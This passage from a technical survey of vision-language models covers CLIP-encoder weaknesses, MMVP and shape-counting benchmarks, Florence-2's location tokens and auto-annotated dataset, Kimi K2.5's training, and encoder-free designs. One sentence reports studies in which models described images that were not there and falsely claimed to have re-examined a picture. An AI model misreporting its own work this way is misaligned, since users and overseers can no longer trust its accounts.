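Larger CLIP-type models solved only part of the problem. The researchers sorted the differences into nine types and tested ten encoders on 15 pairs of each type. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 got 19.3% right, and the best encoder got 39.3%. More data and larger networks helped with colour and the state of objects, but not with the other seven types, which included direction, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, although this was calculated from only nine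 types.

Changing the encoder gave more direct evidence. The researchers retrained LLaVA with a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features:

| Image features | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Half CLIP, half DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| One quarter CLIP, three quarters DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| Both sets of tokens, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

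DINOv2's features helped with visual detail but made the model worse at open-ended answers, probably because CLIP's features already correspond to words. Interleaving both sets of tokens in the LLM's input avoided most of this trade-off. But all these MMVP scores are below 25%, and interleaving raised LLaVA-1.5's score only to 28.0%.

### Counting circles and following lines

MMVP looks for failures where CLIP is known to be weak. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues instead drew simple shapes that require almost no knowledge, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

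| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| Decide whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0% | 31.0% | 77.7% |
| Count nested squares | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.1% |
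| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |
| Average | 24.0% | 58.1% | 77.8% |

The models could separately read the words and recognise a circle, so their difficulty was with exact positions. When the gap between two circles was a twentieth of their diameter, GPT-4o was right only 18% of the time. Image size made little difference. GPT-4o did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro here, although it beat Gemini on seven established benchmarks that look harder.

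The paper's title overstates these results. The models averaged 58% where guessing gives 24%, so they were clearly using the picture. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to the title and to a comparison of the models to a blind person making educated guesses, and preferred to describe the tasks as geometric analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet, so the weakness can shrink from one model to the next, and scores from 2024 are a poor guide to current models.

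Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the order of processing. The encoder summarises the picture before the model processes the question, so it can't prioritise the relevant details, such as the gap between two circles. InstructBLIP's Q-Former does use the question, but it works from features the encoder has already produced. This explanation assumes that the details are missing from those features, an assumption other researchers tested directly.

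### Models that do worse than their own encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what an encoder's features contain with what a complete model can report about them. They used versions of Prism that combine the LLM Vicuna with different frozen encoders. For each of six visual tasks, they got one answer directly from the encoder and another by asking the whole model a multiple-choice question.

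In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four points labelled A to D. For the direct answer, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the features at the marked point and those at each option, then picked the option with the highest similarity. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's features. The blind control received a blank image.

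| Task | CLIP, direct | CLIP, through the LLM | Blind | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, through the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two views | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Decide which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
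| Match art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Find the object that differs | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

The complete model did worse than its encoder on every task, and often no better than it did blind, without the image. (The blind scores are for the model with CLIP.) DINOv2 gave the best direct answers on five of the six tasks, but the complete model built on it was never the best. A poor score from a chat model is therefore weak evidence that its encoder missed something in the image.

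The comparison favours the encoder in one respect, because the direct method is given the locations of the labelled points, while the complete model has to find the labels in the picture, interpret the question and compare two images. Prism's training data contained single images, so it had little training in comparing two. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders had been trained along with the rest of the model, but these are also older systems.

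Fu and colleagues then looked for where the model stops using the information. The direct method still worked on features from the connector and most of the LLM's layers, so the details remained there. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the LLM separately on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of parameters each time. Training the LLM gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

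It also reduced the LLM's preference for certain letters. The researchers measured this with the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones:

½ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

where p(k) and q(k) are the shares of answers and of correct options with letter k. A distance of 0.34 means that 34% of the answers would have to change letter for the two distributions to agree. In matching parts of similar objects, the distance was 0.34 before training, 0.39 after training the encoder or the connector, and 0.08 after training the LLM.

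Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how the LLM uses the visual features, but the LLM itself doesn't always have to change. Lee and colleagues more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on finding the same point in two pictures by training only the connector. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that CLIP's features give the LLM semantic information it can readily use. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, show that whether the final answers are less accurate than the intermediate features depends on the task. In their examples with LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the intermediate features often supported the right object or count when the final answer was wrong, but for spatial relations the final answers were more often right.

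These findings are compatible with MMVP's. MMVP uses pairs of images for which CLIP's single summary vector is nearly the same, but chat models receive the features of every patch, which may still differ. CLIP can encode some details poorly, and an LLM can also fail to use details that the encoder passes on.

### Kimi K2.5: visual skills from text-only fine-tuning

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, found that a model may not need examples of people or other models reasoning about pictures to learn to do it, so visual reasoning may not come mainly from image data. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned it on text-only examples, a method they call zero-vision SFT (supervised fine-tuning).

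The aim was to teach Kimi K2.5 to use tools on images. Earlier methods relied on hand-made examples of simple operations such as cropping or rotating. Kimi K2.5 instead manipulates images by writing Python code, a skill it can learn from text. To estimate the size of an object, for example, it can convert the image to black and white and count the pixels. After the text-only stage, the model could use such methods to locate and count objects and read text in images.

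In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on both text and images gave much worse results on visual tasks that require tools. The Kimi Team give no scores for this comparison and suggest that good visual examples were too scarce. The result shows that a small or poor set of visual examples can hurt performance, but not that images are useless at this stage.

Whether text-only fine-tuning carries over to images probably also depends on how the model was pretrained. Kimi K2.5 had already been pretrained jointly on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and the Kimi Team think this is why skills learned in text carried over. LLaVA's history supports this explanation. Its LLM, Vicuna, had also learned to follow instructions from text alone, but LLaVA could do little beyond captioning pictures until Liu and colleagues trained it on visual instructions. SimVLM, which trained on images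 and text together, could apply a task learned from pairs of sentences to photographs. These models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would give the same text-only fine-tuning to two versions of one model, with and without joint pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning on visual tasks

After text-only fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 sometimes ignored the picture, a familiar weakness. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depends on the outcome, so nobody has to write out the reasoning.

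The method that Lee and colleagues used for their Qwen3 connectors shows how this works. The model writes eight answers to each problem. An answer earns 0.5 for being correct, 0.25 for the right format and 0.25 for including some reasoning. Each reward R is then compared with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the eight:

A = (R − μ) / σ

If two answers score 1.0 and the other six score 0.5 because they have the right format but a wrong result, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. A is then +1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the others, so training raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the rest.

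This reward has the same weakness as an ordinary benchmark, because a model is rewarded as much for guessing correctly from the text as for looking carefully at the image. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the whole question in the image. The Kimi Team used tasks that require the image, including locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems filtered to meet this requirement. Scores on four visual benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, kept rising as training continued.

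Scores on text-only tests rose as well:

| Test | Before visual reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2, questions about long texts | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The Kimi Team suggest that practice at extracting information from pictures made the model more certain on similar text questions, such as those that involve counting. The 2.1-point increase on GPQA-Diamond is small, about four of the test's 198 questions. MMLU-Pro has some 12,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase there. But comparing scores before and after training can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of additional reinforcement learning, which might have helped just as much with text problems. The safer conclusion is that training on visual tasks didn't damage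 the model's text abilities the way it did in Flamingo when DeepMind trained the language model without its original text data.

### Form, reasoning and sight

The evidence is strongest that instruction tuning changed the form of models' answers. It got models that had captioned every picture to answer the question instead, and changes to the training data largely stopped LLaVA from saying yes to everything, with no new image encoder required in either case.

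The ability to reason in text seems to come mostly from the LLM, with instruction tuning letting the model use it to answer questions about pictures. LLaVA's 158,000 training items are too few to teach general reasoning from scratch, and writing out the reasoning before the answer added little to its final accuracy on ScienceQA, although it halved the training time needed to reach a given accuracy. But the transfer is incomplete. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) reports that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the LLMs they contain. To answer a question about a person or building in a picture, the model must identify the subject from the visual tokens before it can retrieve what it learned from text.

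The evidence that instruction tuning improved visual perception is weakest for the models of 2023, whose encoders mostly stayed frozen during that tuning. Later training could make better use of the encoders' output. *DepthLM*, presented in 2026, trained a model on text answers alone to estimate distances accurately, without changing the architecture, and more than doubled the accuracy of most advanced general models. The model needed help identifying the pixel in question and allowing for differences between cameras. But fluent text is still poor evidence that a model has used the image. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites studies from the same year in which models described images that weren't there and claimed to have re-examined a picture when they had not.

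## Florence-2: boxes and outlines written as text (2023)

Captions and chat models' answers describe what is in a picture, but rarely exactly where it is. Three standard tasks require positions. In object detection, a model lists every object of certain kinds and draws a box around each. In grounding, it finds the region that a phrase describes. In segmentation, it marks an object's exact outline or pixels. Specialised detectors compute positions in a separate output head, trained with its own loss. Microsoft's Florence-2 writes positions as text, so a single model with an ordinary captioning loss can describe images, detect objects, ground phrases and outline regions.

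The tests measure how well a predicted box fits the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The main detection score, average precision (AP), is high when a model finds many objects with few false boxes, and is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Pix2Seq, OFA and Unified-IO

*Pix2seq* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) showed that a plain sequence model could detect objects. Google's model writes five tokens for each object: four for the edges of its box, rounded to whole numbers, and one for its category. With a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, it scored 43.0 AP on COCO, compared with 42.0 for two specialised detectors, DETR and an improved Faster R-CNN. Its output was a sequence of tokens, like text, but each category was only an index number, and users couldn't request anything in particular.

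*OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) put words and location tokens into one vocabulary and stated each task as a handwritten instruction. When asked which region a phrase described, Alibaba's model answered with four location tokens. It could also describe a given region. *Unified-IO* (2022) extended the approach to segmentation masks and body keypoints, with one model of 2.9 billion parameters trained on more than 90 datasets.

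*Florence* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Microsoft's first Florence model, a dual encoder trained on 900 million image-text pairs with a contrastive loss. Unlike CLIP's loss, it treated all images in a batch that shared a caption as correct matches for that caption. Florence reached 83.7% on ImageNet without using its training labels and could match images with captions without an adapter, but detection, question answering and video each needed one. For detection, the researchers added a module called Dynamic Head and trained it on 9 million images with boxes, which took a week on 128 GPUs. Question answering needed a second text encoder and a fusion network, and video needed changes to the image encoder.

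### How Florence-2 reads and writes

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Florence-2*, replaced these adapters with a single text decoder. The model works in four steps:

1. DaViT, a vision transformer that alternates attention between image positions with attention between feature channels, turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens.
2. A linear layer maps these tokens to the width of the word embeddings, and the embeddings of a written prompt follow them in the sequence.
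3. A transformer encoder processes the visual tokens and the prompt together.
4. A transformer decoder writes the answer one token at a time.

The prompt selects one of 12 kinds of task. "Locate giraffe in the image", for example, produces boxes, and a request for a paragraph produces a description. These prompts follow fixed patterns, so Florence-2 doesn't take free-form instructions as LLaVA and InstructBLIP do.

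To write positions, the researchers added 1,000 location tokens to the vocabulary, numbered here from 0 to 999. Each stands for one of 1,000 equal strips, or bins, across the width or height of the picture. For a point (x, y) in a picture of width W and height H, the bins are

⌊1000 · x / W⌋ and ⌊1000 · y / H⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take a picture of 640 by 480 pixels and a box with its top left corner at (64, 48) and its bottom right corner at (320, 240). The left edge is at 64/640, or a tenth of the width, which gives bin 100. The top edge is at 48/480, also a tenth. The other two edges are halfway across and halfway down, so the box becomes 100, 100, 500, 500. In detection, the category name accompanies these four tokens as ordinary text.

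Other shapes need more tokens:

| Shape | Location tokens | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 4, for two opposite corners | Detection and grounding |
| Quadrilateral | 8, for four corners, clockwise from the top left | Lines of text, which may be tilted |
| Polygon | 2 for each corner, clockwise | Outlines of objects |

A slanted sign in the same picture, with corners at (64, 48), (320, 72), (320, 120) and (64, 96), is written as 100, 100, 500, 150, 500, 250, 100, 200. Polygons use the same format, with as many corners as the outline needs, but a single polygon can't represent the hole in a doughnut.

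Rounding loses some precision. If a program places each edge in the middle of its bin, the error is at most half a bin. That is about a third of a pixel in a picture 640 pixels wide, but two pixels in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, which matters for a distant road sign. Florence-2's input resolution limits precision more than the bins do. The input is at most 768 by 768 pixels, so each input pixel covers more than five pixels of the photograph's width. In Pix2Seq's experiments with images up to 640 pixels long, 500 bins were enough.

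### 5.4 billion annotations from other models

No human-labelled dataset had captions, boxes and outlines for enough pictures to train such a model. Xiao and colleagues collected 126 million images from five existing datasets and had other models annotate them. The resulting dataset, FLD-5B, came from a three-stage process:

1. **Annotation by specialists.** An object detector called DINO (not the DINOv2 encoder) drew boxes, and a Microsoft service read any text. A captioning model described the pictures. Another detector, Grounding DINO, then located the phrases in the descriptions, and Meta's SAM outlined the objects in those boxes. The researchers also kept human labels that the source datasets already had.
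2. **Filtering.** Software removed captions that listed too many objects or described too little, boxes with low confidence, and boxes that largely duplicated others.
3. **Relabelling.** The researchers trained a model on the filtered data and ran it on the same images. Its predictions were often better than the original labels, especially where those came from alt-text. They merged the predictions into the dataset, trained again and repeated the cycle.

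Large language models were too expensive to run on every image, so Xiao and colleagues used them to write a small set of long descriptions from the existing captions and boxes. They then fine-tuned their own captioner on that set to describe the remaining images.

The total consists of 0.5 billion texts, 1.3 billion pairs of a region and a text, and 3.6 billion links between a phrase in a description and a region. It counts many objects several times. The 1.3 billion pairs come from 681 million boxes with two texts each. Every image also has descriptions of three lengths, and the process located the phrases in each description separately.

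Relabelling can correct random errors. If a detector misses one dog in twenty at random, a model trained on millions of dogs will probably find the missing ones. But relabelling can't correct errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern and repeats it in the new labels. Grounding DINO made errors of this kind. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) show it marking every apple in a picture when prompted for a red one, and they removed phrases with adjectives from their own automatic annotations for this reason. In Florence-2's process, SAM could then draw a precise outline around the wrong apple, and a confidence filter would keep it if Grounding DINO had given it a high confidence score.

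Xiao and colleagues analyse the dataset's vocabulary and the sizes and positions of its boxes, but they don't report how often the annotations are wrong. In a short experiment, they found little benefit from more images. With the number of training examples fixed at 72 million, using 12 million different images instead of 1.2 million raised detection from 18.9 to 19.7 AP and the captioning score from 118.1 to 118.7.

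### Results before and after fine-tuning

Florence-2 comes in two sizes, with 232 million and 771 million parameters, and neither contains a large language model. Both trained on about 3 billion examples. Xiao and colleagues tested the models directly after this training, then fine-tuned each of them on a mixture of public datasets covering all the tasks. These are the results for the larger version:

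| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 135.6 | 143.3 | 143.6 (CoCa) |
| VQAv2 | not reported | 81.7% | 82.3% (CoCa) |
| RefCOCO, finding the described object | 56.3% | 93.4% | 92.6% (UNINEXT) |
| RefCOCO, outlining it, average IoU | 35.8 | 80.5 | 76.9 (PolyFormer) |
| COCO detection, AP | 37.5 | 43.4 | 60.6 (UNINEXT) |

Flamingo, with about 100 times as many parameters as Florence-2, had scored 84.3 on COCO captions before fine-tuning. The comparison gives Florence-2 an advantage because its short training captions came from a model trained on public captioning datasets and resembled COCO's. Florence-2 could therefore learn COCO's style without training on COCO itself.

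The large gains on RefCOCO suggest that the automatic annotations taught the model to find objects but not to tell similar ones apart. RefCOCO's expressions often pick out one person among several, so labels from an annotator that ignores adjectives would hurt performance most there.

Detection remained Florence-2's weak point. The first Florence had reached 62.4 AP on COCO after fine-tuning with its dedicated adapter, 19 points more than Florence-2. AP may understate how well a model that writes boxes as text can detect objects, because it depends on ranking boxes by confidence, and Jiang and colleagues note that such models rarely provide reliable confidence scores.

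### What the image encoder learned

Xiao and colleagues also discarded the text decoder and used the image encoder as the backbone of standard detectors. In one of these, Mask R-CNN, a small DaViT encoder scored 53.6 AP on COCO after Florence-2's training, compared with 46.7 after training on ImageNet's labels. The Florence-2 version matched the ImageNet version with only about a quarter as much detector training, not counting the training of Florence-2 itself.

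Florence-2's encoder started from weights trained with the original Florence's contrastive method, and those weights alone scored 50.4. Contrastive training on captions therefore accounts for 3.7 points of the 6.9-point gain, and Florence-2's mixture of tasks accounts for the other 3.2.

To find out which tasks mattered, the researchers trained three versions on 72 million examples each, then trained all three further on four public tests:

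| Pretraining tasks | Captions, CIDEr | Detection, AP | Grounding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 134.6 | 0.1 | 62.0% |
| Whole image and regions | 134.6 | 29.7 | 79.1% |
| Whole image, regions and outlines | 133.4 | 28.3 | 78.1% |

The version trained on all three levels was best at outlining described objects, with an average IoU of 31.6, compared with 28.4 and 18.2 for the others. Adding outlines to the training slightly lowered the other scores. A model trained only on descriptions of whole images learned almost nothing useful for detection.

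The encoder has to learn about positions. Freezing it left captioning almost unchanged but reduced detection from 19.7 to 6.9 AP. But Karamcheti and colleagues had found that training the encoder on LLaVA-1.5's data made the model worse at locating objects. FLD-5B has billions of boxes, far more than LLaVA-1.5's data.

Starting the text part from a pretrained language model added only 0.1 AP to detection and lowered the average IoU for outlines by 2.9 points. Knowledge of language evidently helps little in writing a list of location tokens, even though the list has the format of text.

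### A loss that ignores how near a miss was

Cross-entropy treats location tokens as 1,000 unrelated categories. If the correct bin is 500 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 whether the remaining 0.8 is on bin 501 or bin 100. Specialised detectors use losses that grow with the distance between the predicted and correct positions.

If all four tokens of the box in the earlier example are too high by one, its IoU with the true box is still 0.99. If only the last token is wrong, at 900 instead of 500, the IoU falls to 0.5. Scoring by exact token match would still rank the second box higher, because it has one wrong token instead of four.

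Jiang and colleagues addressed this with reinforcement learning in Rex-Omni, a model with 3 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The model writes a complete list of boxes, and the reward depends on how well they fit. For each of n true boxes, the program finds the best-fitting predicted box and takes their IoU as rⱼ, or zero if the category is wrong. With m predicted boxes,

recall = Σⱼ rⱼ / n, precision = Σⱼ rⱼ / m

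and the reward is their harmonic mean. Suppose a picture has two dogs and the model finds both with an IoU of 0.9. The reward is 0.9. If it also writes one of the boxes twice, precision drops to 0.6 and the reward to 0.72.

Ordinary training can't penalise such duplicates directly, because the model is always given the correct list so far and predicts only the next token. On COCO detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5, reinforcement learning raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 68.2 to 72.0. Most of the gain came from higher precision, which suggests that the main benefit was fewer extra boxes. The new reward did little for very tight boxes. At a threshold of 0.95, F1 rose only from 15.8 to 15.9, while Grounding DINO scored 23.0.

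### Which object comes first?

The objects in a picture have no natural order, but a text model has to list them in one. Pix2Seq worked best when training shuffled the objects every time. Chen and colleagues suspect that a fixed order makes it hard for the model to return to an object it has skipped. Pix2Seq also tended to stop before listing everything. Adding to the training lists false objects, which the model learned to label as noise, let it continue longer without filling the output with errors. This raised the recall of a pretrained version from 55.4 to 61.6.

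Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *LocateAnything* that listing boxes from left to right, and from top to bottom where the left edges coincide, worked better than random order. The two findings may be compatible, because none of the fixed orders tested with Pix2Seq ran from left to right.

### From one token at a time to whole boxes

Writing boxes token by token is slow, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021. Pix2Seq needs about 35 tokens for an average COCO image, which has seven objects, but a photo of a shop shelf may contain hundreds of objects.

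General chat models often make the problem worse by writing coordinates in ordinary digits. Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, so the coordinate 1921 takes four tokens. ByteDance's SEED1.5-VL also uses digits, on a scale from 0 to 999. Jiang and colleagues count 15 tokens for a box written in digits with separators, compared with four when it is written in location tokens. In a controlled test on COCO, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 49.1 with digits and 50.1 with location tokens, which were also three times as fast.

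NVIDIA's LocateAnything, the model from this work, predicts all four coordinates of a box in one step. It switches back to writing one token at a time if the output is malformed or if the likely values for a coordinate are far apart, which can happen when its predictions are split between neighbouring objects. With this fallback, speed in the same test rose from 3.9 to 13.2 boxes per second and F1 rose to 51.6. Without it, the model produced 16.9 boxes per second, but F1 fell to 49.6.

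*GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) went further with a diffusion model, which starts from a block of 32 blank tokens and fills in several at once, beginning with its highest-confidence predictions. Every token in the block can attend to the others, so the right edge of a box can influence the left one. On COCO, the diffusion model was 2.56 times as fast as a token-by-token version, but its F1 was 60.7 instead of 63.7. A combined mode, which drafts tokens by diffusion and then uses the same network to check them in order, was 4.51 times as fast and lost only 0.74 points.

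COCO is a favourable case for parallel writing. Across 30 tests, the token-by-token version averaged 72.4% and the pure diffusion version 61.8%. On scanned receipts, where the model has to read the text as well as locate it, the score fell from 71.2 to 43.6.

Yu and colleagues also tested recent general models. Their results show how well chat models now locate things without a detection head:

| Model | COCO | Crowded scenes (Dense200) | Described objects (RefCOCOg) | Screen elements (ScreenSpot-Pro) |
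|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundAnything, token by token | 63.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 65.3 |
| GroundAnything, diffusion | 60.7 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 76.0 |
| Rex-Omni | 56.3 | 53.3 | 73.9 | 36.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | 62.8 | 31.2 | 80.5 | 55.1 |

The first three columns give F1 averaged over IoU thresholds, and the last gives accuracy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 71.4% over all 30 tests, almost the same as the token-by-token GroundAnything, which has only 4 billion parameters and specialises in locating things. Small differences on COCO mean little, since Jiang and colleagues had measured 52.9 for Rex-Omni, 3.4 points less than in this table. The differences in crowded scenes are too large to be explained by such variation between measurements. The two versions of GroundAnything had different reinforcement training, so the way they write tokens may not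 explain why the diffusion version did better on described objects and screens.

### Florence-VL: different features for different prompts

Florence-2 can also supply image features to a chat model, as in *Florence-VL* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Florence-2's visual tokens and prompt attend to each other, so the features of a picture change with the prompt. For example, a prompt to read text produces features that emphasise lettering. Florence-VL uses this by running three prompts on every picture, which ask for a detailed description, any text, and objects with their positions. It joins the three vectors for each location with the features from DaViT, and an MLP turns each combined vector into one visual token for the LLM.

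Joining the vectors keeps the sequence at 576 visual tokens. In a test with LLaVA-1.5's data, joining them averaged 50.8 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 50.3 for placing the three prompts' features one after another as 1,728 tokens. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also adapts its features to a prompt, but it uses the user's question, while Florence-VL always runs the same three prompts.

With an 8-billion-parameter LLM, Florence-VL scored 84.9% on questions about scanned documents. Cambrian, which combines several image encoders, scored 77.8% with the same LLM and number of visual tokens. On GQA, which tests general questions, Florence-VL scored 64.4% and Cambrian 64.6%. Florence-2's features may not be the only reason for the advantage on documents, since Chen and colleagues took part of their instruction data from Cambrian's collection and added more examples about documents and charts.

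## Is a separately pretrained image encoder still needed? (2023–2026)

Florence-VL took its image features from a network that Microsoft had already trained for other tasks. Most vision-language chat models also start with a pretrained encoder, usually from the CLIP or SigLIP family, because a good one is free to download and expensive to train. But these encoders were trained to match images with captions, and they can miss details a chat model needs. By 2026, developers had released some models with a new encoder trained together with the language model, and others with no encoder at all.

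### Three designs in released models

| Design | What turns pixels into visual tokens | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | A vision network that has already learned from images, then a connector | Kimi K2.5 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | A vision network that starts from random weights and learns with the LLM, then a connector | Kimi K3 |
| Encoder-free | A small projection of each image patch | Fuyu-8B, Gemma 4 12B, Inkling |

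Kimi K2.5's encoder starts from SigLIP's weights. The Kimi Team trained it on about a trillion more tokens with a captioning loss and no contrastive loss. The texts it learned to predict included alt-text, generated captions, box coordinates and words visible in the picture. The team then trained the encoder and the LLM together.

Moonshot's next model, introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its image encoder, described in the model card *MoonViT V2*, has 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters, and was trained from random weights with the LLM's next-token loss. The reason was stability, according to arxiviq's summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*. An encoder that started from SigLIP caused severe gradient spikes, while the new one trained smoothly and did equally well on visual benchmarks. The two encoders also differed in design, so SigLIP's weights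 may not be the only cause of the spikes.

Adept's Fuyu-8B (2023) was an early encoder-free model. In the basic encoder-free method, a single matrix turns each image patch into a vector as wide as a word embedding. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours is a list of 588 numbers, so for embeddings of 2,048 numbers the matrix has about 1.2 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3's encoder. The LLM's layers have to do the rest of the visual processing.

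EVE (2024) also dropped the encoder from the finished model, but it learned its visual features partly by imitating a pretrained one. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, note that EVE learned slowly and stayed well behind models with encoders. Two recent general-purpose models, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, also omit the encoder. Inkling processes patches with a four-layer network instead of a single matrix. Thinking Machines Lab went back to an encoder for Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, which has one with 292 million parameters, according to Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*.

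### Does an encoder need captions?

Web-SSL (2025) tested whether an image encoder trained without text could be useful to a chat model. It trained large encoders on the images from MetaCLIP's dataset, without the captions, and these encoders matched CLIP-type encoders on visual question answering. Text still played a part, because MetaCLIP had used captions to choose the images, and the chat model learned from written questions and answers.

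Comparisons between released encoders are less favourable to image-only encoders. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested several released encoders in models that answer questions and generate images. SigLIP 2 did best at both tasks, ahead of the image-only encoders DINOv2 and Web-SSL, but the encoders also differed in size and training data.

Brown and colleagues removed those differences. They pretrained the same network on the same images in four ways: with a contrastive loss, with Web-SSL's image-only method, and with the two captioning methods from the CapPa study. When pretraining took up 7% or 15% of the total compute, the finished chat models all did about equally well, as did a model whose encoder had no pretraining. At this scale, the choice between captions and images alone mattered little, because later training with the language model could make up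 for the difference.

### When images should enter training

Developers who train an LLM on images can include them from the start or add them once the model has learned from text. The Kimi Team compared three schedules. Each run used the same total number of text and vision tokens, so a later start meant a higher share of vision tokens afterwards:

| Images enter after | Vision share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Code |
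|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

Starting early gave the best result in every column of the table. The gain was largest in visual reasoning, at 4.8 points over the latest start, but text knowledge improved too. In text reasoning, which is not shown in the table, the early and middle schedules were practically tied.

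Brown and colleagues also found that their models answered visual questions clearly worse when the first 25 to 75% of training used only text, even though the total number of images was the same. A language model that already predicts text well may make too little use of the image, as LXMERT had shown.

Images entered the training of the released Kimi K2.5 about halfway through, so it didn't follow the early schedule from the beginning. Its joint training on images and text continued from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a text-only model that Moonshot had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and added another 15 trillion. Starting again from random weights would have discarded most of the computation already spent on Kimi K2.

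Early mixing also costs something in text performance, but less than one might expect. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained encoder-free models with different amounts of image data. They estimated how much more compute a mixed model needs to reach the same loss on text as a text-only model:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute from simply adding those tokens | Extra compute needed to match text-only loss |
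|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The multimodal tokens must therefore have helped the models with ordinary text. To test whether the images were responsible, Wu, Wu and colleagues (*More Than Seeing*, 2026) trained pairs of models on the same text, replacing every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. Losses on text-only documents never differed by more than 0.13%, so the benefit to text probably came from the words that accompanied the images. On those words, the models without images had a loss 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest, so the models with images made more use of the images as compute grew.

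### Why two controlled studies disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, with and without an image encoder, and found that the encoder had no inherent advantage. The encoder-free models matched or slightly beat the others, mainly at smaller sizes.

Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion after separating three properties of an ordinary image encoder: it has already been trained on images, it has parameters used only for images, and it processes the picture before any text is involved. Removing the encoder removes all three at once, so simply comparing models with and without one can't show which property matters.

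They also changed how researchers count the cost. Most studies treat a downloaded encoder as free, although SigLIP 2's training covered about 10 trillion image tokens. Brown and colleagues instead gave every design the same lifetime compute, the sum over all training stages:

C_lifetime = Σₛ Cₛ

Here Cₛ is the compute used in stage s, including any pretraining of the encoder or the LLM but excluding the final instruction tuning, which was the same for every design. If 60% of the budget goes to training the encoder alone, 40% remains for training it with the language model. That split gave clearly worse results than training everything together from scratch.

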